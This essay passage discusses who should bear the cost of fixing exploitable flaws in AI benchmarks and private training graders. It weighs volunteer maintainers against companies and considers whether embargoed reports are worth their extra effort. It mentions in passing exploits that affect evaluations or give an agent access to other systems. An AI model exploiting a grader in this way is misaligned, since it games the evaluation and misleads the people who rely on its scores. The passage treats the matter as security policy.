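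The hardest objection is that maintainers of smaller projects are often volunteers with day jobs, as *The CVE stigma* (2026) points out. The model counts *F* and *L* the same no matter who bears them, but a volunteer may spend all ten hours of *F* while companies and their customers bear nearly all of *L*. A repair can therefore be worthwhile overall but not for the person who has to make it.

Open Source Security (2026), a site about software security, estimates that an embargoed report, which maintainers must keep private until a fix is ready, takes ten times as much effort as an ordinary bug. The estimate is based on experience, not data. If it is about right, secrecy would turn the ten-hour patch into a 100-hour job, which would no longer be worth doing before a demonstration. The site suggests treating flaws of low and medium severity as ordinary bugs. That would suit a flaw in a few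 benchmark tasks, and maintainers could reserve secrecy for exploits that affect many evaluations or give an agent access to other systems.

Valsorda used to teach his team that maintainers owe security reporters a prompt reply and credit in return for rare insight and for keeping the flaw private. He now thinks language models have made that insight common, and the hard part is working out which reports are real. An outsider who has no established relationship with the maintainer can't do much of that work. He still expects some reports to need special treatment, such as those that describe extremely severe flaws or come from highly trusted people.

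A volunteer who can't investigate a report can at least publish it and mark it as unresolved, which takes minutes and lets others test it. Companies that advertise their scores on a benchmark have more money and more at stake than volunteers, and they can send patches, as Poolside did. A company that runs a private training grader pays its maintainers and bears much of the loss from an exploit, so it can't cite unpaid labour as a reason to skip a ten-hour fix.
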